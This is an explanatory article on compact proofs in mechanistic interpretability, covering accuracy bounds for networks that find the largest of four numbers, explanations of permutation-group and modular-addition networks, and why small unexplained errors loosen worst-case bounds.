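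Their proof starts from the fact that a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values that go into it. Attention produces a weighted average, so the worst imaginable case would put all the weight on the most harmful number in the sequence. A bound based on this case would be valid but useless, because it would allow the largest number to get no attention, and the proven accuracy would be 0%.

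The real weights can't vary so freely, because softmax computes them from the numbers in the sequence. The researchers therefore prove a more specific result about three versions of a sequence: a mixed one with two different small numbers, x and y, one with x in both places, and one with y in both places. For any wrong answer, attention's contribution to the difference between the correct and wrong logits in the mixed sequence always lies between its contributions in the other two. The last number's direct contribution is the same in all three, so if the correct answer has the higher logit in both unmixed sequences, it must also have the higher logit in the mixed one.

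Input order matters slightly because attention scores vary with position. The researchers show that two arrangements cover the worst effect order can have on attention. They handle the separate effect of position on the logits by assuming the most harmful position every time.

The program then counts the sequences the network is certain to get right. Suppose the network passes the check for 45 of the 50 possible small numbers in the example. It must then be correct on every sequence built from those 45, which is 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 7,500. The program counts the remaining 1,425 as wrong, although the network may well get many of them right.

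Repeating this for every combination of largest and last number requires checking about 179,000 cases. The accuracy bound averages 0.953, so about 787,000 sequences are not proven correct in a typical network, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

The cubic proof requires very little understanding of the network. Its program looks up the attention scores for every pair of numbers it needs, so the researchers don't have to assume that larger numbers get more attention, let alone exponentially more. Gross told AXRP that the only insight required is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and that everything else can count as error. Much of the reduction in computation comes from the architecture, which has few separate paths and a softmax that behaves conveniently. A bound of 95% is therefore only weak evidence for a full explanation of how the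 network works, although it is strong evidence about the network's accuracy.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

To get below 64³, a program must avoid checking every combination of three numbers, such as the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues built 100 strategies of this kind. They combined ten ways of bounding the error in attention with five ways of handling the direct path, and built each combination with and without a trick for adding up worst cases. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102.

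All 100 faster strategies begin by grouping the smaller numbers. For each combination of largest and last number, the program groups all numbers at least some gap g below the largest. It assumes that every number in the group draws the most attention, and favors a wrong answer as strongly, as any of them could, even if these two worst values belong to different numbers. It counts the network as wrong on any sequence containing a smaller number less than g below the largest.

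This is practical because of how the recovered algorithm works. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, if a smaller number received all the attention, it would typically favor some wrong answer by about 43. The largest number usually favors the correct answer by at least 7. A rival one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so its harmful effect is still around 13, enough to change the answer. For a rival three below, the effect is only about 1. It therefore makes sense to examine close rivals individually, or give up on inputs that contain them, and to treat distant rivals as a group.

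Most of the gaps in that network were between 1 and 5, and relying on them gives up about 6.9% of all sequences from the start. A straightforward search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, but the search time doesn't count toward the length of the proof, because the program only has to store the gaps and check that they work. For a single small network, running it on every sequence would still take less total effort.

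The trick for adding up worst cases, called "mean+diff", is easiest to explain without the network. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. The smallest value of f plus the smallest value of g is a valid lower limit, but the two may require different values of y. For example, let f be 10 when y = 0 and −10 when y = 1. Let g be −10 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, with both values varying by up to 1 in either direction depending on z. The sum never falls below −1, but the separate minimums add up to −10 − 11 = −21.

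The trick is to average g over z and move this average, which depends only on y, into the first term:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

In the example, the right-hand side is 0 − 1 = −1, the exact answer. The trick works well when g varies a lot with y and little with z. Researchers need to know which parts of the network behave like this, and they know from the recovered algorithm that the last number has little influence on attention. The trick raises the sub-cubic proof's average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 for about the same number of operations.

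Some strategies also avoid calculating the whole attention table. Since the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention, each entry is close to one value for its row multiplied by one value for its column. A table made exactly this way has rank one. Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one patterns and measures the strength of each. In these networks, the first pattern in the attention table is on average about 620 times as strong as the second. The program can calculate the first pattern with little computation and put a limit on the rest. This is the only part of the proofs that uses something like the recovered algorithm, in which larger numbers get more attention.

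The table gives averages over the 151 networks for a selection of strategies. Its last column counts what each proof leaves unexplained.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
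| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention with the cheapest error limit | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct path, approximation alone | 2^21 | 0.0000034 | 2^13 |

At this size, the low-rank strategies weaken the bound and save essentially no operations. They would save operations only with a much larger range of numbers, and even then the savings would be limited, because the program still has to calculate the copying table in full. The researchers found no shorter description of how the weights produce the copying, so they could not shorten that part of the proof.

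The bound in the last row is effectively vacuous, because it corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The proof probably covers only sequences that repeat one number four times, for which it doesn't matter how the network divides its attention. There are 64 of these, but copying fails for the six or seven smallest numbers, which leaves 57 or 58. Approximating the matrices behind the attention table one at a time weakens the bound about as badly, because small errors multiply when nobody can show how they combine.

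### Does a better explanation give a better bound?

Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof contains by how much it leaves out, using a quantity they called "unexplained dimensionality". This is the number of values one would still have to observe to describe the network's behavior fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force treats the network as an unknown function that gives 64 logits for each of 64^4 sequences, so it leaves 64^5, or 2^30, values unexplained. The cubic proof uses the division into tables but treats every entry as unexplained. The three large tables and two small ones have 12,800 entries in total, or 2^14 to the nearest power of two.

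Both counts exceed the 8,320 learned values that fully determine the network's behavior, so the measure is a poor guide to how short a description of the network itself could be. Gross told AXRP that a compact proof compresses the work of running the network on every input, and that a larger description can be better for this if each input uses only a small part of it.

Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Some of this correlation is almost inevitable, because a program with fewer operations can't look up as many separate values. The researchers also found, more informally, that the parts of the proof they could not shorten corresponded to parts of the network they did not understand.

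The evidence on faithfulness comes from differences between the 151 networks. The explanation "attention depends on size" better matches networks whose attention tables are closer to rank one, and those networks tended to get tighter bounds under the same rank-one strategy. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the strength of the first pattern relative to the second accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. For networks trained on sequences of twenty numbers, the figure was 22%.

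This result is limited evidence that a faithful explanation helps. The strategy bounds the leftover error by the strength of the strongest pattern left in the table, so the calculation itself tends to give a better bound for a network with a weaker leftover. The comparison also covers only one aspect of one algorithm.

Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, and proofs that contain more understanding give worse bounds. The researchers recognize this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs with the most understanding are also the shortest, and a shorter proof discards more detail, so bounds can be compared fairly only between proofs of similar length.

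Gross told AXRP that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising for this purpose because they test several qualities that philosophers look for in a good explanation. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Simplicity therefore has a more definite role than in ordinary scientific judgment. A simple explanation may have exceptions, but the bound limits how many inputs they can affect.

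The researchers learned little new about the networks from the proofs, but the proofs did confirm some details. For instance, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the last number can't matter much on that path.

### What the bound covers

The average bound of 0.953 covers all 16.8 million sequences, including the 97% or more that a network was not trained on. It does not assume that untested sequences resemble tested ones. For each network, the cubic proof identifies sequences that the network must get right, and the bound is their share of the total.

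Someone who only wants to know the average accuracy would do better to sample. A few thousand random sequences would give an estimate close to 99.9% with much less work. The proof is more useful when the inputs in real use follow a different distribution, because recalculating the bound doesn't require running the network again. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sequences with close rivals make up 10% of the domain, and that the proof covers 60% of them and 99% of the rest. The overall bound is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.951. If sequences with close rivals make up half of the inputs in real use, the bound becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.795.

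This calculation assumes that the mix of sequences within each group stays the same. If that mix also changes, one can instead add up the new probabilities of the individual sequences that the proof covers. Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor for a distribution far from uniform, because they didn't design the program to focus on the inputs that matter most under that distribution. If an adversary sends only sequences that the proof doesn't cover, the bound falls to zero, even if the network answers all of them correctly.

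The proof applies only to a fixed set of inputs. It does not cover sequences of five numbers or numbers above 63, which the network cannot take as input. The proof also does not show which of the unsettled sequences the network gets wrong. The researchers expect that similar methods could also prove upper bounds on accuracy.

Gross and colleagues treat rounding separately in their proofs and only outline that part. If rounding changes the calculated bound b by less than ε and the network's accuracy by less than ε′, the guaranteed accuracy is b − ε − ε′. They leave proving these limits to future work and expect existing methods to be adequate. They also give a detailed proof for the cubic strategy but only sketch the proof of the main sub-cubic theorem.

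### Longer sequences

The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues trained more networks to find the largest of five, ten and twenty numbers, and reused the cubic proof to get average accuracy bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

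In this case the proof covers most of a domain that is too large to check exhaustively. Sampling still gives a better estimate of average accuracy, which is 99.5% for the twenty-number networks. The proven bound is 11 points lower because it relies on deduction instead of statistical inference, and this gap is about twice as large as for sequences of four numbers.

Reusing the proof was easy because the task and the architecture stayed the same. A new task or architecture generally needs a new argument, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-authored, identifies writing these arguments by hand as the main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models. It proposes building proofs from crosscoders, tools trained to describe a network's activity at many layers with one shared set of features. If researchers worked out how to turn a crosscoder into a proof,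 they could apply the same procedure to any model that has a crosscoder. So far the approach gives useful bounds for individual parts of a small language model, but the errors are too large for a non-vacuous bound on the whole model.

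## When an explanation passes experiments but fails to give a proof

Gross and colleagues had only one explanation of their largest-of-four networks to turn into proofs. The two incompatible explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention are of networks that do a different small task, combining rearrangements of a few objects. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation of those networks and used compact proofs to compare it with the older ones.

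### Combining permutations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. With five cups in places 1 to 5, one permutation swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and another swaps those in places 2 and 3. There are 120 permutations, including the one that moves nothing. Carrying out two permutations in turn has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The order can change the product. If we swap the cups in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3, the cup that started in place 1 ends up in place 3, but if we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in place 2.

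The 120 permutations form a group called S5. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. One member must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it.

The networks take two permutations, x and y, and have to name the product xy, which means y first and then x. There are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. The network has one layer of 128 ReLU units. Unit i has a learned number lᵢ(x) for each first input, rᵢ(y) for each second input and uᵢ(z) for each possible answer, and the logit for answer z is

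b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where b(z) is a constant for that answer. Wu and colleagues trained 100 of these networks on a random sample 40% as large as the full set of inputs, and their accuracy over all inputs averaged 100%.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks in terms of matrices. Each permutation corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if it moves the cup in place j to place i, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the product of the two permutations. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries equals the number of cups that stay in place, so it reaches 5 only for the permutation that moves nothing. To test a candidate answer z, one could multiply the matrices for x, y and the inverse of z and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest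 when z = xy.

On this account, the networks do something similar with matrices that cannot be split into smaller ones, known as irreducible representations. Each unit's weights do combine the entries of a single representation. But the account does not explain how the ReLU units multiply the matrices, the step where the network computes the product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described a different algorithm. To tell whether xy moves the cup in place 1 to place 5, we need to know where y puts that cup and from which place x moves a cup to place 5. If these are the same place, xy moves the cup from place 1 to place 5, and otherwise it doesn't.

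A unit can make this comparison by giving each of the five places a number. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other. The two inputs' numbers cancel when the two places are the same. When their sum is positive, the unit switches on, and its output weights favor the permutations that do not take the cup from 1 to 5. A second unit with all signs reversed covers the negative sums. There are 25 combinations of starting and final places, and the network can narrow 120 candidate permutations down to one by ruling combinations out.

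The permutations that move a cup from one given place to another form a coset. A coset is the set formed by combining one fixed permutation with every member of a smaller group inside the full group. Here, the smaller group consists of the permutations that leave one particular cup in place. The central observation of Stander and colleagues was that each unit's input weights take nearly the same value throughout a coset.

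Stander and colleagues had to do a lot of work to find out why their interpretation differed from the earlier one. They concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions, even in a setting this simple.

### A shape in the weights

Wu and colleagues found that both teams were right about individual units but had missed how the units fit together. This structure is easiest to picture for permutations of four objects. Each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges a tetrahedron's four corners, and Wu and colleagues could read these corners directly from the weights of networks trained on the group of these permutations. For five objects, the corresponding shape has five corners and needs four dimensions.

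Each corner gets a number, its position along a fixed line, and the units add and compare these numbers. In the new explanation, all the units in a circuit use the same line, there is a unit for every ordered pair of corners (25 pairs for five objects), and the output weights come from the same corners.

Call the five numbers h(1) to h(5). In the simplest circuit for S5, the formula of Wu and colleagues reduces to a penalty on each candidate answer z:

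penalty(z) = Σₖ max(0, h(π(k)) − h(k)).

Here π is the permutation that results from undoing y, carrying out z and then undoing x. If z is the correct answer, π moves nothing and the penalty is zero. If the five numbers are all different, any other π moves at least one object to a place with a higher number, so every wrong answer gets a positive penalty. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the smallest penalty for a wrong answer is 2, when π swaps two neighbors. Real networks add up several circuits of this general kind.

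The new explanation also resolves a puzzle about why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another, although both use 4×4 matrices. The common one needs a shape with 5 corners, and therefore at least 25 units. The rarer one needs a shape with 10 corners, and therefore at least 100 of the network's 128 units.

### Comparing the network with an idealized model

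To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and a label for each unit and returns a lower bound on accuracy. As in the proofs for the largest-of-four networks, the bound is valid even if the labels are wrong. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It uses the labels to build an idealized model.
2. It calculates the idealized model's lead for the correct answer, which Wu and colleagues call the margin.
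3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce this margin. The limit combines the largest possible difference between the two models' logits for wrong answers with the amount by which the real network's logit for the correct answer is lower.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin exceeds this limit. Their share of the 14,400 inputs is the proven accuracy.

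This is the argument from the algorithm's lead and the network's error, with a separate error limit for each input.

Symmetry means the second step takes little computation. The idealized model's logits depend on x, y and z only through the combination π. For any fixed x and y, as z runs through the 120 candidates, π runs through all 120 permutations. Every input therefore produces the same 120 logits, assigned to the answers in a different order, so the margin is always the same. The verifier can run the idealized model once, on any input, and apply the margin to all 14,400.

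The third step still checks every input, but it does not calculate all 120 logits for each one. The verifier measures how much the hidden units of the two models differ and multiplies this by the greatest effect such a difference could have on any logit. It treats differences in the output weights similarly. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the group's size, rather than with the cube as in brute force.

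### Half the networks

The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% across the 100 networks. The bound was close to 100% for roughly half of them, including 45 where it was at least 95%, and 0% for the rest. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. These times exclude the search for the labels. Wu and colleagues automated that search, ran it several times for each network, and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

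The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% every time. Its verifier builds an idealized model by averaging the weights over each coset, and this model had a positive margin. But the explanation doesn't specify much of the network. Many sets of numbers cancel in the right places, and some also nearly cancel in the wrong places, where the unit would barely respond. The explanation is also vague about the output weights and leaves out the constants b(z). The verifier assumed the worst case for everything left unspecified, which made the possible error far larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues also trained separate networks without the constants to make the task easier, but the bound was still 0%.

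Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their explanation had failed and found that they departed from it in two ways. In some networks, the line along which the corners are measured changed from unit to unit, so there was no single set of numbers h(1) to h(5). The margin then varied between inputs, and a single run no longer covered them all. These networks also had larger weights and less confidence in the right answers, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In other networks, some of the 25 pairs had no unit. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, but they don't fully understand how the networks reach high accuracy.

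At least one of these departures occurred in 45 of the networks. The average bound was 91.7% for the other 55 and 50.4% for all 100, so the 45 averaged close to zero. All 100 networks fitted what the two earlier teams had said about individual units, but Wu and colleagues learned from the failed proofs that their understanding of nearly half the networks was still incomplete.

The explanation covers fewer networks for some other groups. It failed for 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five (those that an even number of swaps can produce). Shapes that are larger relative to the group seem to make missing pairs more common.

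### Experiments that could not tell the algorithms apart

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation with causal interventions, in which researchers change something inside a network and check whether the output changes as their explanation implies. They swapped the weights for the first and second inputs, reversed the sign of one or both sets, and replaced the ReLU function with the absolute value. All the results were consistent with the explanation.

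Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that cannot use cosets. These networks add whole numbers modulo 53, which means that counting returns to 0 after 52. The numbers 0 to 52 also form a group under this addition. The size of any smaller group inside it must divide 53, which is prime, so the only smaller group contains just 0. Its cosets are single numbers, so the coset explanation does not apply to these networks. The table gives average accuracies over 128 training runs for each task.

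| Change to the network | Permutations of five, Stander and colleagues | Addition modulo 53, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The pattern is the same in both columns. Algebra explains the last two rows. ReLU(s) equals half of s plus half of |s|, and in the permutation networks the s terms cancel when summed over all the units, so only |s| matters. Reversing both signs doesn't change |s|, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the useful part, which makes an accurate network more confident. Any algorithm with this cancellation would pass both tests, whether or not it used cosets. The swap is no more informative, because the network learns the two sets of input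 weights separately, and exchanging them would probably break it whatever its algorithm.

An experiment supports an explanation to the extent that its result would be surprising if the explanation were false, and these results would not have been surprising. Researchers could look for other interventions for which rival explanations imply different results, but they would have to think of the rival first, and in 2023 nobody had described the third explanation. A proof does not require a list of rivals, because the verifier has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out.

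### Reading a high bound and a bound of zero

Wu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it, and that the reverse is true of compact proofs. If the bound is close to the true accuracy, the real network must stay close enough to the idealized model on nearly every input. It is hard to see how this could happen if the explanation were badly wrong.

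This reasoning depends on how much of the explanation the proof uses. The S5 verifier is better evidence for an explanation than the cubic proof, because it compares the network with a model built entirely from the explanation and takes its margin from a symmetry the explanation predicts.

A bound of 0% is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be false, it may be true but incomplete, or the verifier may assume a worse case than it needs to. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier takes judgment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions in their coset verifier may have been unnecessarily harsh. They also found extra conditions under which the coset explanation would guarantee perfect accuracy, but their networks did not closely meet them. The 0% bound therefore means that nobody has yet derived the networks' accuracy from the observation about cosets alone.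 It does not refute that observation, which the new explanation implies.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found tens of thousands of explanations, compared with the three above, for a much smaller network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and many other combinations of simple logic gates give the same result.

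They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of interpreting its units as logic gates that were consistent with its activity. Circuits had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They tested each placement with a causal intervention, changing a variable in the algorithm and the matching units in the network, then comparing the outputs. Both algorithms had placements with perfect scores, 159 in total.

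The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more unit seems arbitrary. They warn that their networks are very different from large language models, but they see no reason to assume the problem disappears with size.

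Prediction often doesn't require knowing which explanation is true. The 85 circuits all give the right answers on the inputs used to select them, so any of them can support a claim about those inputs. Méloux and colleagues mention this pragmatic view as one possible response. But a circuit may fail to predict behavior on other inputs, because two circuits that agree on every tested input can disagree elsewhere, and the units that both leave out may start to affect the output.

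A compact proof doesn't need a unique explanation, since two different explanations of a network can both lead to valid bounds. But the proof has to account for the units outside the circuit. Running the circuit on its own removes those units, so it doesn't show what they do in the full network.

### Addition by rectangles

The earliest explanation of the S5 networks did not cover what the ReLU units do. The same gap existed for modular addition, one of the most thoroughly studied tasks in this field. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) closed much of this gap for networks that add two numbers modulo 59.

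Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. In one algorithm, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named "pizza", the network averages the points for the two inputs a and b. The average lies on the line through the center at the angle halfway between them. The ReLU layer then doubles this angle, which gives the angle for a + b, and the network compares the result with each possible answer c. But the researchers had treated the ReLU layer as a black box. They knew that it doubled the angle only because they had run it on every input, so for this part of the network the explanation saved no work over brute force.

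Yip and colleagues showed how the layer does it. Each unit has its own angle φ, its output weights use twice that angle, and the angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units therefore approximates the area under a curve with a set of rectangles, one for each unit. With infinitely many units the sum would be exactly

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

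where φ goes once around the circle and k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

This turns faithfulness into a textbook problem about the error of a numerical integral. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so one calculation from the widths and positions of the rectangles bounds the error for all inputs at once. The amount of computation grows only with the number of units. In the main network, which uses four values of k, the proven bounds on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose partly because rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

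The researchers trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, every unit used the same frequency k for its input and its output, as the explanation requires. The limits are informative because a limit below 100% rules out a layer that does nothing like what the explanation describes. But they apply only to the ReLU layer and don't prove how often the whole network is right.

Looking inside the layer also explained why networks thought to use the pizza algorithm had logits that better matched a different algorithm, called the "clock". The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The pizza algorithm averages the inputs, so when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the center and its direction is hard to read. The clock algorithm avoids this problem by multiplying the inputs. Yip and colleagues found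 that the networks' main signal followed the pizza formula almost perfectly, but that most units also carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This weaker signal supports the correct answer in just those cases where the pizza algorithm is weak.

### Changing the model to fit the proof

The leftover error limits all these proofs, and changing the network is one way to reduce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, which presents this as a step toward compact proofs for larger models. Any resulting proof would apply to the adjusted network, not the original.

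*Interactions between crosscoder features* changes the explanation instead. Its proof treats each ReLU unit as if only the strongest feature at that unit mattered, and counts the influence of all other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature made up only about 30% of the total at a typical unit. Adding this error to the training objective as a penalty raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the model's activity, and to 80% with 20% more reproduction error.

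In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. The crosscoder itself also became less accurate with depth. On a scale where 1 means the model performs as well as the original, the unpruned reconstruction scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

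## Why small unexplained errors ruin a worst-case bound

A mechanistic explanation of a trained network almost always leaves an unexplained remainder. Researchers often test whether the remainder matters by ablation, which means replacing it with zeros or average values and checking whether the network still works. A proof must instead assume the remainder takes whatever values would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". If the network still gives the right answer with those values, it must also do so with the real ones.

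### Random signs and worst-case signs

Suppose the remainder changes a network's lead for the correct answer by the sum of 10,000 small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and the sum of n errors typically has a size of about 0.01 × √n, which is 1 here. If all the signs agree, the size is 0.01 × n, or 100. A lead of 10 is therefore ten times the typical sum but only a tenth of the largest possible sum. This gap grows with the number of errors, so with a million errors the typical sum is 10 and the largest is 10,000.

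A worst-case bound has to allow for small errors that all have the same sign, because the signs often depend on the input and some input may align them. Suppose an explanation leaves out a part of the network that takes a list of 10,000 entries, each 1 or −1, multiplies each entry by its own weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. The explanation's error is then that total. On a random input, the total is typically about 1 in size, and the chance that all 10,000 terms have the same sign is about 1 in 10^3010. But the input whose entries all have the same signs as their weights gives exactly 100. If the domain includes that input, a claim that the error never exceeds 10 is false, however small the average error is.

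In other cases no input comes close to the worst case, but nobody knows how to prove it without a lot of computation. This happened with the networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

### One table, four matrices

These networks use a table of attention scores that is very close to rank one. Its strongest pattern has a singular value (a measure of strength) of about 7,800, and the next has one of about 13. Gross said on the AXRP podcast that he thought keeping only the strongest pattern even improved the network's performance. By the usual ablation test, the rest of the table therefore does nothing useful.

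The table is the product of four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether they could write a proof that avoids this multiplication and uses each weight only a few times, since that is roughly the shortest proof one could hope for. They removed the strongest one or two patterns from each matrix and calculated their contribution to the table separately. This left a product of four matrices that looked like random noise. They then needed a bound on how much this product could change the difference between two attention scores.

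The table below compares several ways of getting that limit. The last column converts each limit into a difference between input numbers. Before the network rescales the scores for softmax, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so an error of 7 can cancel the advantage of 41 over 40. The limits of 5.7 and 97 come from one network, and the other figures are averages over all 151.

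| How the proof limits the error | Limit | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply part of the product, then ignore signs once | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply everything out, then use only the strongest pattern | 12 | 1.7 |
| Multiply the strengths of each matrix's strongest pattern | 47 | 6.7 |
| Ignore signs at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
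| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,670 | 380 |

The methods that ignore signs lose the cancellation between positive and negative errors. For a product of two matrices A and B, they use the fact that two entries in row r of the product can differ by at most

Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest entry in row k of B − smallest entry in row k of B).

Taking absolute values assumes that every error pushes in the harmful direction. Doing this once gives a usable bound, but doing it at every multiplication makes the bound about 17 times as large.

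The limit of 47 is too high for a different reason. It comes from multiplying together the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. If one matrix stretches by at most 4 and another by at most 1.5, their product stretches by at most 6. It reaches 6 only if the list that the first matrix stretches most comes out pointing in exactly the direction that the second stretches most. For the four leftover matrices, the limits are about 3.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.8, which multiply to 33. But their directions don't line up, so the actual product stretches by at most about 8.4. Both numbers are larger by a factor of √2 in the table because the proof compares two scores.

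The last method uses a matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This takes very little computation but gives by far the loosest bound, because it allows for the possibility that the matrix's rows all lie along one direction.

An error of 2 in the attention scores is harmless when the scores of neighboring numbers differ by 7. If the proof can only limit the error to 97, it guarantees that the largest number gets the most attention only when every smaller number in the sequence is at least 14 below it. About 40% of sequences meet this condition, and the proof that uses this kind of limit guarantees an average accuracy of 31.6%. With a limit of 2,670, the proof can't rule out that 0 gets more attention than 63, since their scores differ by only about 440. It then establishes almost nothing about sequences that contain different numbers, so its accuracy bound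 is trivial.

Gross and colleagues also checked how random the leftover matrices were. In one network, they replaced the entries with randomly drawn values 100 times. The largest error averaged 1.31 with random entries, compared with 1.85 in the real network, a difference of about four standard deviations. The real errors therefore reinforced each other somewhat more than chance would explain. That did no harm in this network, but a calculation that assumed random entries would have underestimated the error.

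### Why multiplying out isn't enough

In a network this simple, the researchers can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices. Each entry of the resulting table already includes all the cancellation, and the same table applies to every input. Gross told AXRP that this multiplication doesn't take too much compute even in a large model with a vocabulary of 50,000. The serious difficulty arises when nonlinear steps separate the matrices.

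Errors that cancel before a layer of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, may not cancel if each one goes through the layer separately. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. For a single input, one can delete the inactive units and multiply the remaining matrices. Another input may activate different units and need a different product. A layer of 100 units has up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of active units. Filan, AXRP's host, suggested that considering all the possibilities is basically equivalent to running the network on every input, and Gross agreed.

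A proof can avoid this by carrying an error limit from one layer to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* does this in its plan for proofs about language models. If εₗ is the limit after layer l, then

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where δₗ is the new error from that layer and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose each of 20 layers adds an error of 0.01. If no layer magnifies differences (K = 1), the final limit is 0.2. If every layer can double them, it is about 10,500. A real layer may shrink most differences, but K has to cover the one it magnifies most, even if the actual errors never resemble it.

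### Activity that matters somewhere else

Gross distinguishes noise that does nothing anywhere in the network from activity that is noise to one circuit but important to another. The second kind arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. Two random vectors of length 1 in that space typically overlap by about 0.01, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Among a million such vectors, the largest overlap would probably be around 0.07.

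Because features overlap, a circuit that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If 100 others are active at full strength and each overlaps by 0.01, the interference is typically about 0.1 when the signs are random. In the worst case, when all the signs agree, it is 1, as strong as the feature the circuit reads. We can't remove the other features because other circuits use them, so the proof has to show that they don't interfere much.

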